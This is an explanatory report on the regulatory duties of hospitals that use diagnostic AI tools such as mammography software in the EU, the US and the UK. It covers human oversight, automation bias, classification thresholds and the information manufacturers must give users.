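# Human oversight and transparency duties for clinical AI: what users of diagnostic algorithms must do

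## What diagnostic AI tools do and who is responsible for them

A diagnostic AI tool is software that analyses patient data, such as a scan or a tissue slide, and gives a finding, score or suggestion that a clinician uses in diagnosis. The European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all have rules that affect these tools, and regulators expect a person to oversee their use. Human oversight means arrangements that let a person understand, question, override or stop an AI system while it is in use.

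In *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026) describe an invented but realistic case from mammography, the X-ray imaging of the breast. A radiologist is working through a busy screening session with a tool that highlights suspicious areas on each mammogram. When the tool highlights nothing on one examination, the radiologist signs the report as negative without looking closely, and misses a small mass with spiky edges that the tool had also missed.

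A blank result like this one is usually correct. Most women who attend screening do not have breast cancer, so a radiologist who trusts a blank result will be right nearly every time, and may learn of a mistake only months or years later. The radiologist in the example was qualified, present and free to disagree with the software, but did not assess the image independently. Rules on human oversight are largely meant to ensure that this independent assessment happens.

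### Marks, scores, queues and draft reports

MammoScreen 5, from the French company Therapixel, is a typical current product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, cleared it for sale in June 2026. According to the file that the FDA (2026) published with the clearance, the software marks possible lesions on a mammogram and classifies each as a mass or asymmetry, a distortion, or calcifications (specks of calcium). It gives the position of each finding and a suspicion score from 1 to 10. Each breast gets the score of its highest-scoring finding, and the whole examination gets the higher of the two breast scores. An examination score of 8 therefore doesn't show how many other findings there are. The physician sees all this while reading the images, which is called concurrent reading.

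Triage software gives much less information. The FDA's *Product Classification* database defines it as software that identifies or prioritises time-sensitive images for review and provides no other information from its analysis. For example, a tool that checks head scans for bleeding moves a suspicious scan up the worklist, the queue of examinations waiting for a radiologist, but does not show where the bleed might be. If it misses a bleed, the scan stays in its normal place in the queue, with no other visible sign of the error.

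Scores can also determine how much human attention an examination gets. In a screening trial that Conti and colleagues describe, software sorted mammograms into low-risk (scores 1 to 7), intermediate (8 and 9) and high-risk (10) bands. Two radiologists read each high-risk mammogram, and one read each of the others. Some researchers propose a "rule-out" score below which no radiologist would read the mammogram or check whether the software had missed something. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to choose that score.

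The newest kind of output is draft report text. MammoScreen 5 can fill in an initial report with the type and position of chosen findings. Other tools write whole passages. Aidoc (2026), a clinical AI company, announced in June that the FDA had given its "breakthrough" designation to First Read, software that drafts report text from chest X-rays. That status can speed up a review but does not permit sale. Neither First Read nor its rivals had FDA authorisation in late June 2026, although radiology practices were already using such tools in research studies, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026). The FDA (2026) was still settling its approach to devices built on generative AI and invited comments on a discussion paper until 19 October.

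Draft text takes more work to check than a mark, which directs the radiologist to one place in the image. A sentence such as "the lungs are clear" covers everything in the lungs, so the radiologist can verify it only by reading the image in full, which is the work the draft was meant to shorten.

### How a threshold turns a score into a flag

Most of these tools first score how suspicious an image or a lesion is. Mammography tools commonly use a scale of 1 to 10 or 0 to 100 (*Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection*). A threshold then turns the score into a flag. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) used a tool that scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and they counted an examination as flagged when its score equalled or exceeded the threshold. With a threshold of 50, a mammogram that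 scores 50 is flagged and one that scores 49 is not, although the software rated them almost alike. The absence of a flag therefore means only that the score fell below the threshold, not that the software found the breast to be healthy.

The table shows invented counts for 1,000 mammograms, 10 of them from women with cancer, at a threshold of 50.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
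| Flagged | 8 (true positives) | 99 (false positives) | 107 |
| Not flagged | 2 (false negatives) | 891 (true negatives) | 893 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

A false positive is a healthy case that the tool flags, and a false negative is a diseased case that it misses, like the mammogram in the opening example. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the tool flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 891 of 990, or 90%.

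A radiologist needs to know how likely cancer is given the tool's output, which neither figure provides. In the invented example, 8 of the 107 flagged women have cancer, about one in 13, compared with 2 of the 893 unflagged women, about one in 450. Most flags are therefore false alarms, and almost all unflagged women are cancer-free, even though the tool misses a fifth of the cancers. Both results are mainly due to how rare cancer is among the women screened.

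Now suppose the hospital lowers the threshold to 30, and the tool flags 9 of the 10 cancers and 198 of the 990 healthy cases. Sensitivity rises to 90% and specificity falls to 80%. The programme gains one cancer at the price of 99 more false alarms. Blum and colleagues chose their thresholds with the Youden index, a standard formula that adds sensitivity and specificity and subtracts one:

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1

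The best threshold by this measure is the one with the highest *J*. In the invented example, *J* is 0.70 at both settings, so it gives no reason to prefer either one. Someone still has to decide how many needless recalls one detected cancer is worth, and how many recalls the staff can handle.

The right threshold may also depend on the X-ray machine. The tool that Blum and colleagues tested gave systematically lower scores to images from one manufacturer's machine than to those from two others, so using a single threshold for all three missed more cancers in that manufacturer's images. A hospital cannot safely assume that a threshold that works at one site will work at another.

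### The chain of responsibility

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, distinguishes between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system and markets it under its own name. For a diagnostic tool, this is usually the device manufacturer. A deployer is the organisation or professional that uses the system under its own authority, such as a hospital. The same organisation can be both, for instance when a hospital builds a tool for its own patients.

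The manufacturer declares the tool's intended purpose, meaning the use, users and patients it designed the tool for. For MammoScreen 5, the users are physicians qualified to read mammograms and the patients are women undergoing mammography. The manufacturer also tests the tool and writes the instructions for use, which state the tool's purpose, performance, limits and oversight measures. The manufacturer's duties continue after the sale. In its clearance letter to Therapixel, the FDA reminded the company that its labelling must be truthful and that it must report adverse events and review and document design changes, including those that need no new clearance.

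Some of the manufacturer's duties create work for the hospital. According to an FDA file that the firm Innolitics reproduces online, Therapixel's plan for certain future updates to the previous version, MammoScreen 4, is to email users at least two weeks before deploying an update, and users can opt out during that time. The chance to opt out protects patients only if somebody at the hospital reads the email, understands what will change and has the authority to refuse.

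The hospital chooses the tool and is best placed to judge whether its patients and machines match the tool's intended purpose. It trains the staff, gives them time, monitors the results and takes the tool out of service when something goes wrong. It also names an overseer, who monitors the tool's use and can disregard, override or stop it. The overseer may be the radiologist who reads the images, but one radiologist sees only some of the tool's results. The radiologist in the opening example could have overruled one blank result, but someone would have to review thousands of examinations to notice that the tool had begun to miss more masses since an update.

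The individual clinician decides about the patient, and US regulation includes this in the definitions of the products. For software that characterises lesions, the entry *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, leaves decisions on diagnosis and treatment to "the clinical user". The definition that covers MammoScreen adds that such software does not replace a complete review by the clinician, who also considers other information from the image and the patient's history. Therapixel describes the reader as "the sole decision-maker". This wording establishes who decides, but it doesn't give the reader more time for each case. It also suits manufacturers, because it places responsibility for a missed cancer first on the reader.

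Patients have few duties in this chain, though mistakes in it can harm them. They report symptoms and medical history that the software may never receive. They can also ask questions, complain or seek compensation.

The regulator sets the conditions for sale, examines the manufacturer's evidence and collects reports of malfunctions. In April 2026 the FDA refused to exempt certain radiology AI products from review before sale, citing uneven performance between devices, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (*FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*, Becker's Hospital Review). A regulator does not see individual mammograms and seldom knows how a particular department organises the reading of images.

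### Approval, sign-off and oversight

People often treat approval of a product, sign-off on a result and oversight during use as if one could stand in for another.

Regulators approve a diagnostic tool as a product, before it is sold. In the United States, most such tools are "cleared", which means the FDA has found them substantially equivalent to a device already lawfully on the market. The evidence can be quite narrow. MammoScreen 5 uses the same algorithm as its predecessor, so Therapixel tested the software alone, on 9,789 examinations, to show that it could handle new combinations of images. The FDA accepted this without a new study of radiologists using the tool. Therapixel had run such studies for earlier versions, comparing radiologists with and without the software. Neither kind of test can show how carefully a particular department will read mammograms when it is busy.

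Sign-off concerns one result for one patient. A clinician who signs a report takes responsibility for it. The signature in the opening example was valid, even though the report missed a cancer. A signature shows that someone accepted the conclusion, but not how closely that person looked at the images.

Oversight continues for as long as the tool is in use. It needs people who understand the output, have grounds and time to question it, and can overrule it or switch the tool off. A clearance letter or a file of signed reports does not show that a department has this oversight.

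### Information for users and information for patients

Users need enough detail to judge when to rely on the tool. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document of 29 January, illustrates what this involves. Clinical decision support is software that offers a health professional information or recommendations about a patient. The FDA recommends that developers describe the data behind the algorithm, so that professionals can assess whether those data represent their own patients. It also recommends that developers describe the results of clinical studies, including any groups for which performance is untested or varies widely. The output should show when information about the patient is missing or corrupted, and the most relevant information should come first to avoid overloading the user. The guidance is mainly about simpler software that is not regulated as a medical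 device. Tools that analyse medical images are regulated as devices, but radiologists need the same information from them.

Patients and doctors need different information about a diagnostic tool, and a hospital has to provide both kinds. A woman waiting for her result may want to know whether software helped read her images, whether a person also looked at them, and whom she can ask about it. Sensitivity figures for each type of X-ray machine will not help her much. Doctors need to know where the tool tends to fail, which a leaflet assuring patients that a doctor checks every result does not cover.

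### Automation bias

In the same guidance, the FDA defines automation bias as "the propensity of humans to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system" and names two kinds of resulting error. An error of commission is following incorrect advice, and an error of omission is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. The opening example shows an error of omission. The tool marked nothing, so the radiologist did not look closely and missed the mass.

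These two errors do not correspond one-to-one with false positives and false negatives, because either kind of false result can lead to an error of commission. A radiologist commits one by recalling a healthy woman because of a false flag, despite a sound first impression. Conti and colleagues give an example involving a false negative, in which a tool highlights a lesion but assigns it a low malignancy score. The radiologist has noticed subtle spikes at the lesion's edge, but sets the worry aside because of the score and reports the lesion as probably benign. A biopsy later shows invasive cancer. They classify the case as anchoring, the habit of holding on to the first piece of information, but it also fits the FDA's description of following incorrect advice. The distinction matters for prevention because a radiologist can question a specific reassuring score, but when the tool marks nothing,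 the only safeguard is a full search of the image.

The FDA notes that automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because the user has too little time to consider other information. This is a problem for triage software, which is meant for urgent cases.

Experiments show that clinicians over-rely on AI, but clinicians can also show algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust and avoid automated advice, especially after seeing it go wrong. Conti and colleagues warn that this can lead radiologists to dismiss cancers that a tool has correctly found. A radiologist who has dismissed a long run of false flags may well dismiss the next one, even though about one flag in 13 is a cancer in the invented example above.

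## Working out which rules apply

No single law contains all of a hospital's duties for a diagnostic AI tool. Some rules bind the manufacturer and reach the hospital only through the instructions for use. Others cover X-rays, patient data or discrimination, and bind the hospital whether or not it uses AI. The AI Act adds duties for deployers, but most of them start only in 2028. A hospital can work through the question in this order:

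1. Describe the use in writing: which data go into the tool, what comes out, who acts on the output, and for which patients. Compare this with the manufacturer's intended purpose.
2. Find out whether the tool is legally a medical device where the hospital operates. If it is, ask for the certificate or clearance letter and check that it covers the version on offer.
3. Settle the hospital's role. A hospital that uses a bought tool as supplied is a deployer, but one that builds, rebrands or alters a tool may take on a manufacturer's duties.
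4. List the other laws and standards that bind users, such as those on radiation and data protection.
5. Mark each rule as binding now, binding from a later date, or guidance.
6. Go through the list again when the tool, its use or the law changes.

Most of the difficulty lies in the status of the product and the role of the hospital.

### Why the EU treats most AI devices as high-risk

The AI Act reserves its strictest requirements for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 6(1), a system belongs to that class if it meets both of these conditions:

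- The system is itself a product under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or is a safety component of such a product.
- That law requires a third party to assess the product before it goes on the market or into service.

Section A of Annex I lists the Medical Device Regulation and the regulation on in vitro diagnostics, which covers tests on samples such as blood or tissue. The third party is a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Under Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation, software that supplies information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher, and a notified body must assess software in any of those classes. A tool that marks lesions on mammograms therefore meets both conditions. Software in class I, the lowest class, generally does not, because its manufacturer can assess it alone.

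Device law, not the AI Act, creates the need for third-party assessment, and the high-risk label follows from that need. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, amending law (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026, confirms this reading in its recitals, the explanatory statements that precede its articles.

Under certain conditions, Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without involving a notified body. As Article 6(1) of the AI Act is worded, a diagnostic tool built this way would not be high-risk under that provision, which is odd because no outside assessor need have examined it.

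AI systems can also be classed as high-risk under Annex III, which lists sensitive uses, including the triage of emergency patients. The duties for these uses start earlier than those for medical devices. Software that moves suspicious head scans up a radiologist's worklist could arguably fall into both categories, so an emergency department that relies on it would be prudent to plan for the earlier date.

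The Act also applies to hospitals and companies outside the EU that deploy an AI system, if people in the EU use its output (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's markup of the amended text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). For example, it covers a reading service in London that uses an AI tool to report scans for a hospital in Dublin. Free, open-source software is not exempt if it is high-risk. Systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research are exempt, but a product meant for the market does not become a research system because a hospital first tries it in a study. The Act's separate exclusion for testing before sale does not cover tests in real-world conditions.

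### What applies now and what starts in 2028

The Digital Omnibus moved the start of the high-risk duties for medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For the uses in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. Legislators delayed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems, and the obligations of providers and deployers. It therefore applies to a hospital's duties to follow the instructions for use, assign overseers and keep logs.

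Many tools will stay outside the new duties for longer. Article 111(2) of the Act gives a grace period to systems already on the market, and the European Union clarified in the Omnibus that this covers a whole type and model. If a manufacturer lawfully sold one unit before the cut-off date, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. If the cut-off follows the new start date, a hospital could buy a tool in 2029 that still falls under the old rules because the model first went on sale in 2027. The Act of 2024 set a separate deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for use by public authorities, so a public hospital should ask its lawyers whether it counts as one. The purchasing file for each tool should record when the model first went on sale in the EU and whether the supplier regards any later update as a significant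 design change.

Some parts of the AI Act already apply to hospitals. The bans on certain practices and the rule on AI literacy, meaning staff's ability to use AI knowledgeably, have applied since February 2025. The Omnibus softened the literacy rule, so providers and deployers must now take measures to support the development of AI literacy rather than ensure a sufficient level of it. General transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, but they matter more for a chatbot that talks to patients than for software that marks mammograms. The device regulations and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, apply in full regardless of the AI Act's timetable.

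### When a hospital becomes a provider

Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a deployer such as a hospital can become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that a manufacturer would have. This happens if the hospital puts its own name or trademark on the system or substantially modifies it. It also happens if the hospital changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

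A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the intended purpose. The hospital in the earlier example lowered its threshold from 50 to 30. If the manufacturer's assessment covered both settings, the change was planned and the hospital remains a deployer. If the hospital retrains the software on its own images and the manufacturer did not plan for that, the hospital has probably become a provider.

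Use outside the intended purpose is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital uses a chest X-ray tool intended for adults on images of children. The rule about changing a system's purpose applies only to systems that were not already high-risk, and this one was. The hospital has not changed the software either. The better reading is that the hospital remains a deployer and, once the duties start, breaches its obligation to follow the instructions for use. It does not take on the manufacturer's documentation duties, but if a child is harmed, it has no evidence from the manufacturer to support that use.

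Article 25 is one of the provisions that start to apply to medical devices in August 2028. Until then, device law determines whether a hospital that alters or builds a tool has become its manufacturer.

### The dispute over medical devices

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of the two medical device regulations, COM(2025) 1023, which would also move them from Section A to Section B of Annex I to the AI Act. Only a handful of the Act's articles apply to products in Section B, and none of those articles imposes duties on hospitals that use the products. Requirements for AI in medical devices would come through device law instead.

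MedTech Europe, the device industry's trade association, supports regulating AI devices under device law alone. It argues that device law already requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring after sale, and that a second set of rules adds cost and delay. The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME) and Health Action International, a non-profit that works on access to medicines, oppose the change because they expect it to weaken protection for patients.

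The disagreement is about how much the two sets of rules overlap. In the Omnibus, the legislators said that the AI Act complements product law without duplicating it, because it addresses risks specific to AI such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and lack of transparency. That supports the doctors' side, but the legislators also accepted that the rules can overlap. A new Article 2(13) allows the Commission to limit particular AI Act requirements for products in Section A where the product law gives equivalent or higher protection. The Commission must adopt the detailed rules by 2 August 2027.

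The Commission can use this power to limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the provider's duties to supply information and design for human oversight, but not Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. Under this compromise, manufacturers may get relief from duplicate requirements, but hospitals keep all their duties.

A move to Section B could have the opposite effect. The Omnibus moved machinery there and requires the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, along with several provider duties, into machinery law. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26. If legislators treated medical devices the same way, manufacturers would still have to design tools for human oversight, but hospitals' EU-wide duty to provide that oversight would disappear unless another law included it. The industry's complaint about duplication is weakest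 here, since the device regulations contain little on how hospitals should supervise software they have bought.

The Omnibus left medical devices in Section A, so the AI Act's duties for them still stand. COM(2025) 1023 is a separate proposal and has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it. A hospital planning for 2028 should check the progress of that proposal at least once a year and watch for the Commission's guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law, due by 1 August 2027.

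### The United States: product rules and user duties

The FDA regulates medical devices as products. It generally does not regulate medical practice, and federal law protects a practitioner's freedom to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. A radiologist who uses a cleared tool for something outside its label does not break FDA rules by doing so, although the manufacturer may not promote that use. Mammography is a partial exception, because under a separate federal law the FDA certifies facilities and sets qualifications for the physicians who read the images.

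For a US hospital, then, the first thing to establish is whether the software is a device at all. Congress excluded some decision support from the definition in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. To qualify, software must meet four criteria, all of them about what it is intended to do:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from in vitro tests, or signals and patterns from equipment that takes measurements of the body, such as a heart monitor.
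2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient, or other medical information such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

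For example, software might suggest possible diagnoses for a patient with stomach pain after reading the patient's symptoms and a blood test result from the medical record. The FDA counts a single, clinically meaningful test result as medical information, so this software would meet the first two criteria. It would fail the first if it also read a continuous stream from a glucose sensor, because it would then be analysing a pattern. It would meet the third because it gives a doctor a list of options, but giving the same list to the patient would make it a device. Whether it meets the fourth depends on how much of its reasoning and underlying data the doctor can see, and on whether the doctor has time to review them. According to the FDA, software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet this criterion.

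Software that analyses a scan is always a device, even if it explains each finding perfectly, because software must meet all four criteria to avoid being one and the first rules out analysing medical images. The FDA reads this criterion broadly. "Medical image" includes pathology slides, skin photographs and even pictures taken for non-medical purposes, if the software analyses them for a medical one. Measuring a nodule, separating normal from abnormal structures and detecting an irregular rhythm in an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) all count as analysis.

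Unlike the image itself, a radiologist's written report is medical information, and so is a summary of what a legally marketed detection tool found. In one FDA example, a program takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary for the report, including a specific diagnostic recommendation based on clinical guidelines, for a professional to revise and finalise. The FDA does not intend to enforce device requirements for that program. In a second example, the program also analyses the image to produce the findings, and the FDA treats it as a device under its oversight. The two drafts might look identical on the screen, so a hospital has to ask the supplier what the software takes as input.

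In January 2026, the FDA issued guidance that relaxed the third criterion. Under its 2022 guidance, software failed that criterion if it gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, or a risk score for a specific disease. The FDA still regards a specific output or directive as a failure, but where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, it now intends to exercise enforcement discretion. This means that it will not enforce the device requirements, although the software is still legally a device. The discretion can cover a program that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from blood pressure, smoking history and similar data, but not one that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours.

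This relaxation does not cover software that analyses images, but it allows more diagnostic software of other kinds to reach hospitals without FDA review. Such a product may lawfully lack a clearance letter, but the hospital then has no regulator's assessment to start from and has to examine the evidence itself. The guidance is non-binding, and the FDA can change it more easily than Congress can change the statute.

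In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, which includes nearly all hospitals. A 2024 rule under that section applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", whether or not they use AI. It also requires users to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that take variables such as race, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. An image-reading tool that uses no such variable may still perform worse for one group of patients. The duty to look for input variables would then be of little help, but the general ban on discrimination would still apply.

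State law adds duties that differ by state. Since September 2025, for example, Texas has required practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review the records it creates and to tell patients about its use. A hospital group with sites in several states therefore needs a list of duties for each state. State medical boards and the courts also hold clinicians to professional standards, which apply regardless of the FDA's view of a product.

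The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, issued voluntary guidance on responsible AI use with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. Hospitals would find its recommendations on local testing and monitoring much harder to decline if the Joint Commission added them to its accreditation standards.

### The United Kingdom: existing duties and planned reform

The EU's AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, apart from cases such as the London reading service. The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 govern devices there, while Northern Ireland follows the EU's device regulations. The British rules are based on older EU directives and can put diagnostic software in a lower class than current EU law does. A hospital should therefore ask which class a tool is in and whether anyone other than the manufacturer assessed it, as well as whether it is a registered device.

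For X-rays, CT scans and nuclear medicine, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 already contain something close to an oversight duty. They require the employer to ensure that a clinical evaluation of each exposure is recorded, and to have written procedures for who is entitled to make it. An entitled person has to make the evaluation, so a tool's output alone does not satisfy the regulations, however accurate the tool is. The regulations do not cover ultrasound or MRI, which involve no ionising radiation, so a department that uses AI for both X-rays and MRI will have a statutory procedure for X-rays but may need to write its own for MRI.

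The National Health Service (NHS) has its own clinical safety standards in England. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health IT, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that deploy it. Under DCB0160, a hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, keeps a log of hazards and produces a safety case, which is a reasoned argument that the system is acceptably safe in its setting. The hospital draws on the manufacturer's safety case but still has to produce its own. In the mammography example, a blank result leads a tired radiologist to skip the full search. That hazard belongs in the hospital's own log because it depends on how the department works.

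The UK government plans to change the framework. In September 2025, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates devices, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare as an independent advisory body. The Commission gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people and published 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026. *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (MHRA, 2026) describes its proposal for staged authorisation, in which a new AI model would first work under close supervision and gain fuller authorisation after showing that it was safe in practice. The Commission also called for continuous monitoring throughout a device's use, a way for the public to search for safety information about individual products, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

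The evidence behind these proposals includes workshops that the Health Foundation, a charity that was the Commission's research partner, held with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. The workshops show what a small group wanted after in-depth discussion, but they cannot show whether oversight provides the safety people expect. Jennifer Dixon, the Health Foundation's chief executive, said the real test would be whether the NHS had the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely.

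The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This commits the government to a direction but places no new legal duty on hospitals. Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026) reports that the MHRA committed to issuing draft guidance by December 2026 on managing changes to AI devices, and to consulting in 2027 on which AI software counts as a device and how to classify it. The agency has also started a new phase of AI Airlock, its programme for testing regulatory approaches with developers, to study how to monitor devices once hospitals are using them.

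### A hard case: a scan uploaded to a chatbot

A doctor on a night shift is unsure about a chest X-ray. No radiologist is free, so the doctor uploads the image to a general-purpose chatbot and asks whether it shows a collapsed lung. The chatbot answers that it does not, and the doctor sends the patient home.

In the EU, the first step is to establish the chatbot's intended purpose. The AI Act defines this as the use the provider has specified, and Osborne Clarke's text of the definition includes promotional and sales materials as well as instructions and technical documents. A ban on medical use in the terms of service therefore does not settle the question if the company's advertisements show doctors uploading scans. A company that promotes its chatbot for diagnosis has given it a medical purpose, and should have it assessed as a medical device before selling it for that use. If the company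 has neither promoted nor intended such use, a doctor who uploads a scan is using the chatbot outside its purpose. This is probably what the Act calls "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning misuse that a provider could have expected from ordinary human behaviour.

The doctor's single upload probably does not make the doctor or the hospital a provider under Article 25. The rule about changing a system's purpose can apply to a chatbot, which is a general-purpose system, and diagnosing a patient is a medical purpose. But one upload changes neither the system nor how anyone presents it, and it would be strange if a single question made a doctor responsible for a manufacturer's technical file. This argument would be much weaker if the hospital issued a protocol telling night staff to check X-rays with the chatbot, or built an application around it for that purpose. The hospital would then have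 given the system a new, lasting purpose, one that would normally require a notified body.

A hospital in that position could hardly comply, because it would need documentation of how the model was trained and tested, which only the chatbot's developer has. Article 25 requires the original provider to cooperate with a new one, unless the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Article 25 does not yet apply to medical devices, so an EU hospital's immediate problems are data protection and, if it has in effect put its own diagnostic software into service, device law. An X-ray that can be linked to a patient is health data under the GDPR, and the doctor's private account probably lacks the contract and safeguards that the GDPR requires.

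In the United States, software intended to analyse the X-ray fails the first of the four criteria, so it does not qualify for the decision support exclusion. Under the wider legal definition, whether a chatbot is a device also depends on whether it is intended for a medical purpose. If the developer markets it for reading scans, the FDA can treat that function as a device. Otherwise, uploading the X-ray looks like a decision within medical practice, and the doctor answers for it to the hospital, the state medical board and possibly a court. Sending an identifiable image to a company without a suitable agreement with the hospital would also generally breach HIPAA, the federal health privacy law.

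The doctor might instead paste in a radiologist's written report of the X-ray, with no patient details, and ask for possible explanations of the findings. The software would then not be analysing an image, so this use would not fail the first criterion. It could still fail the fourth, because the decision is urgent and the doctor has little time to examine the basis for the answer.

A British hospital would face similar questions about intended purpose and data protection. It would also have to show who made the clinical evaluation that the radiation regulations require. The chatbot cannot make that evaluation, but the doctor can if the employer's procedures entitle them to. An NHS hospital in England would probably have no safety case for a chatbot it never chose to deploy. In all three places, the sensible policy is to forbid uploading patient images to software the hospital has not approved,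 and to give night staff a quick way to reach someone who can read the scan, because some doctors will probably ignore the ban otherwise.

### The rules by jurisdiction

The table covers the main rules for a hospital that uses a diagnostic AI tool, as they stood in early December 2026.

| | Binding now | Binding later | Guidance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Medical device regulations, mainly on manufacturers; GDPR; AI Act rules on prohibited practices, AI literacy and general transparency | 2 December 2027: high-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as emergency patient triage. 2 August 2028: high-risk duties for AI medical devices, including Articles 25 and 26, unless a later law such as COM(2025) 1023 changes them | Commission guidelines on combining the AI Act with product law, due by 1 August 2027 |
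| United States | FDA device law, mainly on manufacturers; federal mammography standards; section 1557 on discrimination; HIPAA; state law; accreditation standards, as a condition of accreditation | Depends on the state | FDA guidance on decision support; Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI guidance |
| United Kingdom | Medical Devices Regulations 2002 in Great Britain and EU device regulations in Northern Ireland; radiation regulations; data protection law; DCB0160 for the NHS in England | No start date yet for laws to carry out the National Commission's recommendations | The Commission's report; the government's response; MHRA guidance on changes to AI devices, promised in draft by December 2026 |

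## Getting and checking the information that comes with a tool

Most of what a hospital knows about a diagnostic tool before buying it comes from the company that sells it, mainly through the instructions for use. Manufacturers also prepare a much fuller technical file for notified bodies and authorities, which hospitals do not normally see. If a figure is missing from the instructions, the manufacturer may have it, so it is worth asking.

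### What Article 13 of the AI Act asks for

Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to supply instructions that are concise, complete, correct and clear. For medical devices the duty starts in August 2028, and models already on sale may be exempt for longer. Hospitals can use Article 13's list of required information now as questions for manufacturers, since any manufacturer that plans to launch a new model in the EU after that date will have to prepare the answers anyway. The table follows the text of the Act in Osborne Clarke's markup and adds the decision that each item helps with.

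| What the instructions must contain | What the hospital can decide with it |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | Whom to call when the tool fails |
| Intended purpose | Whether the planned patients, users and setting fall within it |
| Accuracy and its metrics, robustness, cybersecurity, and circumstances that may affect them | Whether to buy the tool, and which local conditions to test first |
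| Foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | What to cover in training and local rules |
| The tool's ability to explain its output, where applicable | What a reader can examine when a result looks wrong |
| Performance for particular groups of people, when appropriate | Whether to exclude some patients or read their images differently |
| Input specifications, or other relevant information about the training, validation and test data, when appropriate | Whether the hospital's scanners and imaging protocols suit the tool |
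| Help with interpreting the output, where applicable | What staff should conclude from a score, a mark or a blank result |
| Changes that the provider planned at the first assessment | Which updates to expect and when to test again |
| Human oversight measures | Which tasks to assign, and how much staff time they need |
| Computing needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Whether the IT department can run the tool, and at what cost |
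| How to collect, store and interpret logs, where relevant | Whether the hospital could later reconstruct what the tool showed for one patient |

The oversight measures can change the business case for a tool. If the instructions are written for a radiologist who reads every image in full before looking at the tool's marks, the hospital cannot count on shorter reading times.

Several items, including performance in particular groups, are required only "when appropriate" or "where applicable", and the provider is the first to judge whether they apply. The item on data has a further weakness, because it requires input specifications "or" other relevant information about the datasets. A provider could argue that a list of compatible scanners is enough, and leave out where the training images came from.

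Article 15 also requires the instructions to declare the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but neither article specifies which metrics. A manufacturer might therefore give only the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUC of 0.95 means the tool ranks cases well, but it doesn't show how many diseased cases fall below the threshold the hospital will use. The hospital should ask for sensitivity and specificity at that threshold.

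The provider's duty to inform continues after delivery. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to believe that its system breaches the Act must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform deployers where applicable.

### What device law in the EU already requires

Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation has its own, now binding, list of what instructions for use must contain. It includes the intended purpose, the target patients and intended users, the expected clinical benefits, the performance characteristics, the remaining risks, any warnings, and the training that users need. For software, the manufacturer must also state the minimum hardware, network and security requirements.

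Much of this overlaps with Article 13, but the device list does not expressly include performance by patient group, a description of the training data, or help with logs. These requirements could be lost if the Commission uses its power to limit Article 13 for medical devices, because a manufacturer could claim that a general statement of performance already gives equivalent protection.

EU hospitals also have less public material to compare with a supplier's claims. Manufacturers must publish a summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and devices in class III, the highest-risk class. Most diagnostic software is in a lower class.

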